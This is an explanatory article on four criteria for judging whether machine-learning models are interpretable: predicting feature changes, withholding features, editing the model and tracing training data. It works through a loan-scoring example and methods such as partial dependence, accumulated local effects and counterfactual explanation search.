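# Four criteria for interpretable models: predicting feature changes, withholding features, editing the model and tracing training data

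## What the four criteria ask of a model

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A computer finds the rule by fitting it to examples. A bank might fit one to the records of past borrowers and use it to score new applicants. Each input, such as an income, a word or a patch of an image, is a feature. Interpretability is how well people can understand such a rule. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, but a few practical abilities recur in their proposals, and four of these can serve as criteria for judging a model. A person should be able to predict how the output would differ if a feature had another value, say what the model does when it lacks a feature, correct a chosen behaviour without disturbing the rest, and trace an output back to the training examples responsible for it.

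### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. Accuracy is calculated from only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so it doesn't measure how the model reached those predictions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) inferred that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something accuracy cannot capture. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but cannot directly optimise for ethics or legality. Test examples also tend to come from the same pool as the training examples, so high accuracy is good evidence about similar cases but weak evidence about others. For example, one pneumonia model rated asthma patients as lower-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

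In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only the text of the question. One of them scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that also received the X-ray (47.9% and 46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was present, the same text-only system scored 91.8%, mostly by answering yes. A system that answered yes every time would have scored 100%.

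To find out which systems used the image, the researchers kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that accepts images, changed none of its correct answers because it answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so its answers depended on the image but hardly on the disease. The four systems whose answers did follow the image still kept about half of their correct answers after a swap that made those answers wrong.

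*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Four leading models of 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when the researchers supplied no images. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading image-reading systems and human radiologists on the held-out test. Part of the problem is that the benchmarks' wording leaks answers, but a reader who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell whether a high score comes from those leaks or from a competent model.

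The gap can exist without any leak. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a neural network accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were new to it. When the researchers worked out the force law its predictions implied, they got a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. Its examples include language models that correctly judged whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of the two.

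### Four questions about one loan

A small lending model makes the criteria concrete. A lender fits a score *s* to past loans by least squares, the standard method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

*s* = −1.0 + 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands, and the lender approves a loan when *s* ≥ 0. One applicant has an income of 40 and 2 missed payments. Her score is −1.0 + 1.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the lender refuses the loan. The population averages are an income of 50 and 1 missed payment. An applicant with those values would score 0.2 and get the loan.

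| Criterion | The question | In the applicant's case | How an assessor checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual feature change | What if this feature were different? | What would her score be with 1 missed payment? | Enter the new value and run the model again |
| Withholding a feature | What if the model did not have it? | What would her score be if the lender had no income figure? | Blank the feature, average over its values or refit without it |
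| Editability | Can someone change this behaviour? | Can the lender soften the penalty for missed payments and leave the treatment of income alone? | Edit the model and compare its outputs before and after |
| Data attribution | Which training data produced this output? | Which past borrowers pulled her score down? | Remove those borrowers and refit the model |

Changing a feature is easy to confuse with withholding it. An income of zero means the applicant earns nothing, which counts against them. Withholding the income leaves their earnings unspecified, so someone has to decide what number, if any, to use in its place. That number is the baseline value, and the population average of 50 is one of several options.

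Editing the model changes the rule for every later applicant, whereas changing or withholding a feature affects only one applicant's record. Data attribution traces the weights 0.04 and 0.8 back to the old loans from which least squares computed them. Loans to other borrowers would have produced different weights, and perhaps a different decision.

### Where the criteria come from

Lipton's paper is the usual starting point, largely because he refused to treat interpretability as one thing. He separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from explanations that people extract after training. Transparency has three levels in his scheme:

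- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, as they do for linear models, where they can prove that fitting converges to a unique solution.

Explanations produced after training include verbal justifications, visualisations, descriptions of what the model responds to near one input, and explanation by example, such as showing similar tumours to support a diagnosis of malignancy. Lipton somewhat distrusted all of these, because developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones. He asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term and then show that the model meets the definition.

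Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, discussed simulatability and proposed a definition they considered better. They called a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. This definition combines two of the four criteria, predicting feature changes and editing the model. In one respect it is weaker than simulatability, since anyone who can simulate a model can predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold.

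That weakness is useful for large models. Weld and Bansal describe a linear model that judges whether a text is positive or negative from thousands of words. Nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind, but a single word's weight is enough to show what would happen if the writer had left that word out, which is a case of withholding. They later sketch an interactive system that would let users ask which training examples most influenced a decision and adjust the model. All four criteria therefore appear in the paper, although Weld and Bansal never list them.

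*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets three standards for an explanation: predictive accuracy, meaning that the model fits the data; descriptive accuracy, meaning that the interpretation captures what the model has learned; and relevance to a particular audience. These standards apply to an answer to any of the four questions. Predictive accuracy matters because we learn little about the subject from a faithful account of a model that fits badly. Relevance is often missing from other lists. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomics model, and all of the interpretations can be correct.

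A more recent grouping comes closest to the four questions. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether they attribute an output to the input features, the training data or the model's internal components. A separate research community, with its own vocabulary, grew up around each, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the techniques are much the same. A researcher can grey out part of an image, delete a training example and retrain, or disturb a group of neurons, and in each case the score is how much the output changes. Work on components is relevant to editing a model, since people who know which part produces a behaviour have some idea where to intervene.

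There is no standard list of criteria for interpretable models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) says the field lacks a standardised theory of what makes a model interpretable for a given person, and proposes one. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) calls current research ill-posed and proposes three conditions: users can predict the model's outputs, the model's variables mean what people take them to mean, and the model belongs to a class that its users can reason about. Lee and colleagues require claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

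A different set of criteria would also be defensible. These four leave out algorithmic transparency, for example, and reveal little about whether a model's internal variables match human ideas. Their advantage is that each leads to an experiment an assessor can run.

### Simple and complex models

The difficulty of the experiments depends on the kind of model. The loan score is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive model, often called a GAM, also adds up one term per feature, but each term can be a curve, called a shape function, so a person can plot the effect of age or income separately. A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A rule list is similar but uses a chain of if-then rules. Nearest neighbours keeps the training examples and predicts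 from the few that most resemble the new case.

People can read the rule of such models directly when the models are small, so they count as simple models here. Complex models cannot be read this way. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. A neural network passes the features through layers of small calculations. It may have billions of weights, and a single weight means little by itself. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and its features are the words, or fragments of words, in the text it receives.

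A model's family does not determine whether it is interpretable. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, distinguish transparency from understanding. Anyone can inspect every split of a huge decision tree, but almost nobody will understand it until someone extracts a few short rules. A short linear model is no easier to understand if another program computed its features and they don't correspond to anything a person could name.

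People can misread small models too. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users shown a diagram of a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, though it may not be. A readable structure gives an assessor a good chance of answering the four questions, but the assessor still has to check the answers.

Weld and Bansal report that simple additive models that also include terms for pairs of features can compete with tree ensembles and neural networks when the number of meaningful features is moderate. But when there are millions of features, as with text, sound, images and video, models that people can read perform much worse than more complex ones.

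### What counts as passing

An explanation can sound right but be wrong, so a model shouldn't pass a criterion just because its explanation satisfies the person who asked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the language model Steerling-8B, reduces the requirement to two conditions, agreement and validity.

Agreement means that the explanation predicts the result of an intervention before anyone runs it. Let Δ be the change in output that the assessor observes after intervening, and let Δ̂ be the change worked out beforehand from the explanation alone. The explanation agrees with the model if

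|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in an agreed family, where ξ is the error that the assessor will tolerate.

Suppose the lender replaces the loan formula with a neural network, and according to an explanation of a refusal, each missed payment lowers the score by 0.8. The assessor writes down the prediction that one fewer missed payment will raise the score by 0.8, then changes the record and runs the network. If the score rises by 0.75, the error is 0.05. If it rises by 0.3, the error is 0.5, and the explanation fails under any reasonable tolerance, even if it sounded sensible. The assessor writes the prediction down first because people can fit a story to almost any result once they have seen it.

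Validity requires that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, or that its developers prepared it for them by some other means. Otherwise the altered input is out of distribution, unlike anything the model learned from, and the output shows how the model extrapolates. A network that has seen an income for every applicant will still return a number when somebody deletes the income, but that number is little evidence of how the network uses income in ordinary cases. Madsen and colleagues deal with this by hiding words at random throughout training, so that the model learns from inputs with hidden words. For edits to a model's internal variables, they require values within the range that the variables took in practice or that training sampled.

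The condition is sound, but it suits a developer that trains its models this way, and most existing models would fail it for most withholding tests. An assessor who cannot meet it should probably choose a baseline value close to the training data and treat the result as weaker evidence.

Agreement also applies to the other criteria, with small changes. An explanation that supports an edit has to predict which outputs will change and which will not. One that attributes an output to training data should predict how the output would change if the developer removed those examples and trained the model again. Madsen and colleagues' system retrieves training texts that the model represents in a similar way to its output. They do not attempt to predict the effect of removing those texts, and they state explicitly that similarity is not causation. The two are easy to confuse because a list of similar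 examples looks the same as a list of influential ones.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the words in an explanation are right. Madsen and colleagues describe an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Predictions about the effects of turning the variable up or down could all come true even if the label misdescribed what the variable contains.

Even a careful test leaves open choices that can reverse its verdict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three common measures of whether an explanation is true to a model can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, sufficiency tests whether the features that an explanation names are enough to support the output without the others, while comprehensiveness tests whether the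 output collapses when those features are removed.

Suppose a lending model refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone leads to a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would refuse the applicant even without it. The measures disagree because they test different claims. A lender who says "because of the bankruptcy" could mean either that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal or that the applicant would have been approved without it.

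Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting. Their example is credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must by law state their principal reasons. Official guidance requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually scored, but lenders may select them in more than one way. For example, they may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The same applicant could receive different reasons under the two methods, and both sets would be lawful.

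An assessor therefore has to specify the audience, the features, the range of changes and the tolerated error before testing. The audience matters because an explanation that lets a statistician predict the model may be useless to a loan officer, and the features must be described in terms the audience understands. The range needs limits because an explanation can hold for small changes to income and fail for large ones. The assessor must also decide whether the tolerated error applies to the average case or to every case. For the loan score, an assessor might specify loan officers with a calculator as the audience, income and missed payments as the features, incomes from 20 to 120 and up to 6 missed payments as the range, and an error of at most 0.05 in every case tried.

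Fixing these beforehand prevents anyone from choosing a test because the model passes it. In their X-ray study, for example, before running the swap with opposite labels, Lotfinia and colleagues set the rule for separating systems that use the image from those that ignore it.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

The four criteria are all about the model. For example, anyone can calculate from the formula that the applicant's score would be 0.4 higher if her income were 50 instead of 40. Whether she would be more likely to repay the loan if she earned 10,000 more depends on facts about the world that can't be calculated from the formula. Past borrowers with high incomes may have repaid more often because they also had steadier jobs, and a pay rise would not make her job steadier.

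*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the formal reason. A model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, because the model computes it from them. The real outcome may instead cause the inputs or share a cause with them. For example, a program might diagnose infections from temperature and other symptoms. The infection causes the fever, so a pill that lowers the temperature will change the program's output without treating the infection.

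Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, compare the two kinds of question in recruitment. "Does race affect the chance of an interview?" is a question for causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of real interventions. "Would the model have put this candidate forward if her résumé had listed Python?" is a question about a model, and it is far easier to answer for an individual. Nobody can observe one person both with and without a treatment, so researchers in causal inference estimate average effects across groups. An assessor can run a model on the same applicant twice, with and without Python on the résumé, and compare the results.

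*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which applied explanations based on feature changes to automated decisions such as loan refusals, notes that its approach does not rely on knowing the causal structure of the world. Much of the appeal of these explanations comes from this convenience, but it becomes a problem when someone reads them as advice. Shmueli and colleagues warn that a model can diverge from reality and lead people to make changes that have no effect on what they care about.

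Credit scores are already an example. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. It is correct to explain to them that the model gives a higher score for a better ratio, but raising their limits doesn't make them more able to repay. If enough borrowers do this, the score predicts repayment less accurately.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) states that conclusions about a model carry over to the world only if the model, and the way people translate the situation into its inputs, preserve the essential structure of the real process. Ordinary training on past records does not ensure this. Murdoch and colleagues allow a more modest use, in which researchers draw a causal hypothesis from a relationship found in a model and then test it with causal inference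 methods and experiments.

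## Predicting the effect of a feature change in a simple model

A person can often predict how a feature change will affect a simple model's output without running the model, because its structure shows how each feature enters the calculation. The method and the likely mistakes depend on the kind of model.

### Weights and odds ratios

In a linear model, the change in the score is the feature's weight multiplied by the change in the feature. In the loan example, the applicant starts from a score of −1.0 and needs at least 0.

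| Change to her record | Change in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed payment instead of 2 | −0.8 × −1 = +0.8 | −0.2 | Refuse |
| No missed payments | −0.8 × −2 = +1.6 | 0.6 | Approve |
| Income of 65 instead of 40 | 0.04 × 25 = +1.0 | 0 | Approve |

She is 1.0 short, so her income would have to rise by 1.0 / 0.04 = 25, to 65. Removing one missed payment raises her score as much as 20,000 of extra income would, but she still doesn't get the loan. Someone can therefore predict the score correctly and still get the decision wrong, so an assessor should say which one they are testing.

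Lenders and hospitals often want a probability instead of a score. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum *z* in the same way and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Raising a feature by one unit then multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by e^weight, instead of adding a fixed amount to the output. This multiplier is called the odds ratio.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example in which a feature has a weight of 1.61, an odds ratio of about 5. Alice has a predicted risk of 10%, so her odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. One more unit of the feature raises them to 0.556, a risk of 35.7%. The same change takes Bob from 25% to 62.5%. The weight is the same for both, but Bob's risk rises by more, and only he crosses the 50% line into the high-risk group.

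The researchers then tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan on logistic models with two features. Participants saw the weights, an input and its output, and predicted which way and roughly how far the output would move if one feature changed. They mostly got the direction right, since it follows from the sign of the weight. For the size of the change, the most common answer was "don't know" and the least common was the correct one. When the models used a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 instead of the S-shaped logistic curve, most answers about size were correct.

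Participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at, so some probably failed because they didn't have the formula. But a customer who receives only a list of weights is in the same position. The straight-line version is unacceptable where the difference between 97% and 99.99% matters, because it turns risks below about 7% into 0% and risks above about 93% into 100%.

### Curves, trees, rules and neighbours

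In an additive model, the effect of changing a feature is the difference in height between two points on that feature's curve. Weld and Bansal reproduce the age curve from a model of pneumonia deaths. The risk is low and flat below age 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. One more year makes almost no difference at 15 but a large one at 85, so the reader needs the starting value as well as the new one. The curve's height is in log odds, so anyone who wants a probability still has to do Alice and Bob's conversion.

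A decision tree uses thresholds instead of weights or curves. Suppose the lender fits a small tree that first splits applicants by whether they have 2 or more missed payments. Those with 2 or more need an income of at least 60 to get the loan, and everyone else needs at least 30. Our applicant, with 2 missed payments and an income of 40, is refused. Raising her income to 59 doesn't change the decision, but raising it to 60 gets her the loan. Removing one missed payment also gets her the loan, because it moves her to the branch where an income of 30 is enough.

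To predict how changing a feature affects a decision tree's output, a person follows the tree again with the new value. If no question on the original path concerns the feature, changing it has no effect. The work can vary a lot between inputs to the same tree. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree in which one input reaches its answer at depth 5, after 17 elementary operations, and another at depth 10, after 32.

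In a rule list, the first rule that fits decides the case. For example:

1. If the applicant has 3 or more missed payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 60, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has any missed payments, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Our applicant is refused under rule 3, but with an income of 60 she would be approved under rule 2. Somebody with 3 missed payments would be refused at any income, because rule 1 applies before rule 2. A person who reads only rule 2 would wrongly predict that a high enough income gets them approved.

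Nearest neighbours gives no general rule for how changing a feature affects the prediction. Suppose the lender finds the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant and approves the loan if most of them repaid. A higher income can change which five are closest, and the effect depends on the records near her new position. An assessor can work out the effect of a specific change by measuring the distances again, but no statement such as "each missed payment lowers the score by 0.8" holds across applicants. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) treats the reverse question, whether some nearby input would get a different answer, as a search problem over the stored data. The procedure is easy to describe even with billions of stored points, so The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* calls the method interpretable in a sense. But a person can understand the procedure and still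 be unable to predict the effect of an extra 5,000 of income.

### Where the reading goes wrong

A single weight or curve describes a feature's effect for everyone only if that effect doesn't depend on the other features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses bike rentals as an example. On working days rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A plain additive model has one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns and loses accuracy. Adding terms for pairs of features recovers the accuracy, but then the hour appears in one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. To predict the effect of a later hour, someone has to add up the differences across all eight.

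The paper's solution is two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. This closes 83% of the gap in error between the two older designs, and 25 participants answered questions more accurately from such plots than from the surfaces. A smaller version of the problem remains because the temperature curve also depends on the hour, since temperature matters during the day but barely at night. Moving from afternoon to night therefore also switches the temperature curve, so the hour's plot needs a special mark to warn the reader of the jump.

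A person can predict the effect of a change in a linear model even when the model has too many features to simulate, as Weld and Bansal's example with thousands of word weights shows. A reader can also predict the effect of swapping one word for another by comparing their weights, because the rest of the sum stays the same. Pairwise terms make such predictions harder, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs. The pneumonia model already had 56 components to look through.

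Changing one feature can also change another that is calculated from it. Suppose the lender's formula also included debt repayments as a share of income, with a weight of −2. An applicant who earns 40 and repays 10 a year has a share of 0.25. If her income rises to 50, the income term adds 0.4, but the share also falls to 0.20, which adds another 0.1. Someone who looks only at the income weight misses that 0.1, a fifth of the total effect. Features that are only correlated, such as income and years in a job, don't have to change together, so whoever asks for a prediction needs to specify what stays fixed.

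A simple model can be hard to understand if its features mean little to people. The Gradient's essay describes a linear model that recognises handwritten digits using one weight per pixel. The weights are meaningless to a reader as a list, but show the shape of the digit when arranged as an image. The author also trained two small decision trees of the same depth. The tree that used nameable features, such as brightness and the number of corners, reached 33% accuracy. The tree that used raw pixels reached 50%, but nobody could say why it split on those pixels.

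People can also misjudge the effect of familiar words. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words whose effect in a sentiment model is counterintuitive. Without an explanatory display, participants judged the direction of the effect correctly only 50% of the time. Most of the displays that the researchers added improved these judgements.

People can mistake a feature's contribution for the effect of changing it. Many explanations list how much each feature contributed to a score compared with the average applicant. Someone with no missed payments, where the average is 1, gets a contribution of +0.8 from that feature, but the positive sign doesn't mean that more missed payments would help. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a feature's current contribution to infer the direction in which to change it. Participants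 also assumed that a trend they saw for one applicant would hold for others, which is safe for the score in the lender's formula but not in a model with interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar mistake in published papers, which have claimed that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the amount of its contribution.

Even a correctly read weight describes only the model, and a feature with a large weight may not cause the outcome. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecasting model and a television presenter who repeats its forecasts. Their forecasts are identical, so a linear model could put all its weight on the presenter's and predict just as well, although the presenter cannot forecast the weather.

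### How well people do in experiments

To test how well people can predict the effect of a feature change, Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression or a very small neural network by hand, using a worksheet, and then to give the answer for a slightly changed input without redoing the worksheet. The results supported the common belief that people can handle trees and logistic regressions better than neural networks, and accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. Sankaran (2024) points out in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that calling a model simulatable doesn't measure how much effort the simulation takes, a gap that counting operations addresses.

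The models had at most five features, and the answers were only yes or no. This probably explains why logistic regression did well here and badly with the JPMorgan staff. It is much easier to tell whether a decision flips than to estimate a change in probability.

The best-known experiments ask a further question, which is whether people who can predict a model also use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

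price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others studied ten apartments for practice. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate.

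People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions much better than the other groups. People who saw the eight-feature model with its weights guessed worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. A negative weight on the total number of rooms, which offset the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms, may have confused them.

Although people with the visible two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, they followed those predictions no more closely on the ten ordinary apartments than people with the hidden eight-feature model. All groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

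The last two apartments were included to test whether people would correct a bad price from the model. One was a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because of its large weight on bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no such difference to how far people departed from the model's price. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results.

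Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some received a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they received no warning, but made no significant difference when they did.

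These results are better evidence against expecting people to notice errors unprompted when shown a model's weights than against simple models, though they are sometimes taken as the latter. The researchers designed the traps by reading the bathroom weight and working out where it would produce absurd prices, and an assessor looking for faults can do the same. For everyday users, the experiments suggest asking for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and flagging unusual cases.

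No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments, which covered only laypeople and one kind of model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) shows participants the curves of an additive model of bike rentals, but it studies whether people are willing to rely on an algorithm, not whether they can predict its response to a change.

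## Predicting the effect of a feature change in a complex model

Anyone who can run a neural network or a large tree ensemble can measure the effect of a feature change, even though they can't work it out by inspecting the model. They copy the input, change the feature, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs, which gives an exact answer however complicated the model is. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a network. An assessor enters the applicant's record with an income of 50 instead of 40, and the score rises from −1.0 to −0.7.

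A comparison like this also shows the effect of only one change for one applicant. In the linear formula, a single comparison gives the income weight, which is enough to predict the effect of any income change for any applicant. A network has no such constant, so another 10,000 of income might raise the score by 0.9 or lower it, and the same increase might do nothing for somebody with no missed payments. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since ten features with ten values each make 10 billion records. An assessor who has to run the model to learn the result hasn't predicted it, and needs a summary of earlier runs to predict new ones.

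### Curves that summarise many runs

The most direct summary is an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve. The assessor takes one person's record, moves one feature through a range of values and plots the model's output. If *f* is the model and rest_i is everything else in person *i*'s record, the curve is

ICE_i(v) = f(v, rest_i)

Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all *n* people in a dataset:

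PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ_i f(v, rest_i)

The average is easier to read but can hide differences between individual cases. If a higher income raises half of the scores by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5, the partial dependence curve is flat, and a reader would conclude that the model ignores income. The individual curves would show both effects.

Correlated features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the network uses income and existing credit limit, both in thousands, and each of four past borrowers has a limit equal to a quarter of their income. For people like them, the network's score is 0.02 × income. When the limit is more than half of income, the network subtracts 2. No borrower in the training data came close to that ratio, so training did not correct this behaviour. The table gives each borrower's ICE curve and the average.

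| Borrower | Actual income | Credit limit | Score at income 20 | Score at 40 | Score at 60 | Score at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 60 | 15 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| D | 80 | 20 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Partial dependence | | | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

According to the partial dependence curve, raising income from 20 to 40 increases the score by 1.4. For borrower A, the only one who earns 20, the same change increases the score by 0.4. The curve is wrong about A because half of the average at 20 comes from out-of-distribution records that pair a low income with a high limit.

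Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid most such records. The assessor divides the feature's range into intervals with edges z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on. Within each interval, they use only the people whose actual value lies there, move each of them from the lower edge to the upper edge, and average the changes in output. The curve adds up these averages from the bottom of the range to *v*:

ALE(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) × Σ_i [f(z_k, rest_i) − f(z_(k−1), rest_i)] − c

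Here *k* runs over the intervals up to *v*, *i* runs over the n_k people in interval *k*, and *c* is a constant that makes the curve average zero. In the example, A and B are in the interval from 20 to 40, and each gains 0.4. C gains 0.4 between 40 and 60, and D gains 0.4 between 60 and 80. The running total is 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and subtracting its average of 0.6 gives −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The steps of 0.4 match the network's behavior for ordinary borrowers.

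ALE can mislead about unusual cases, though. If D lost a well-paid job and their income fell to 20 while the limit stayed at 20, the network would return −1.6, a fall of 3.2, but the ALE curve suggests a fall of only 1.2. An assessor would probably do best to use ALE for the general trend and ICE curves for unusual cases, and to mark where each curve leaves the range of realistic records. Both methods compare one value of a feature with another, unlike Shapley values, which divide an output among the features and so don't show the effect of changing one.

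### The nearest change that alters the decision

People who have been refused a loan often want the reverse of a curve. They know the output they want and ask what would have to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* treats this as a search. Training a network keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the altered record *x′* that minimises

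λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The actual record is *x*, and *y′* is the target output, such as a score of 0. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and *d* is the distance between the two records. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. The researchers raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

The formula has no term for plausibility or for features that cannot change, so the search has to account for both by limiting which records it considers.

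For the distance, the paper suggests adding up the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD makes a change of 10,000 in income count for less where incomes vary widely. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the answer is short enough to state in a sentence.

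The search works the same way on any model of this kind, so the original loan formula can stand in for a network to keep the arithmetic easy to check. The applicant earns 40, has 2 missed payments and scores 1.0 below the target. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. One unit of distance then raises her score by 0.4 through higher income or by 0.8 through fewer missed payments, so the search changes only missed payments. With λ at 1, it stops at a score of −0.625, because going further would increase the distance by more than it reduces the penalty. With λ at 10 it reaches −0.0625, and with λ at 100 it is within 0.01 of the target. As λ grows, the result approaches a record with 0.75 missed payments.

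A person can't have 0.75 missed payments, and the researchers ran into the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They searched for the change that would give each student an average predicted grade, and some of the answers set race to 0.3 or −0.4. They solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the nearer result. The same method works for the loan, where the nearest approved records with 2, 1 and 0 missed payments are at distances of 2.5, 1.5 and 2. The best answer is therefore 1 missed payment and an income of 45.

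The choice of distance can change the answer completely. The researchers tried three distances on the same students, and the table shows the results for one student after the remedy for race.

| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unweighted | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
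| Absolute changes divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Grade-point averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a large change in grade-point average looks small without weighting. The unweighted search gave one student an average of −1.6 and another 8.4.

In the loan example, the nearest change depends on how much incomes vary among the people in the data. If the MAD of income were 25 instead of 10, raising her income to 65 would be a distance of only 1.0 and would be the nearest change. If the MAD were 20, an income of 65 would be exactly as near as an income of 45 with 1 missed payment, and the formula doesn't break ties. The paper recommends giving people several different answers, which the search can find by starting from different random points. This seems right, since the applicant knows better than the lender which change she could manage, and a lender that reports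 only one answer can pick whichever suits it.

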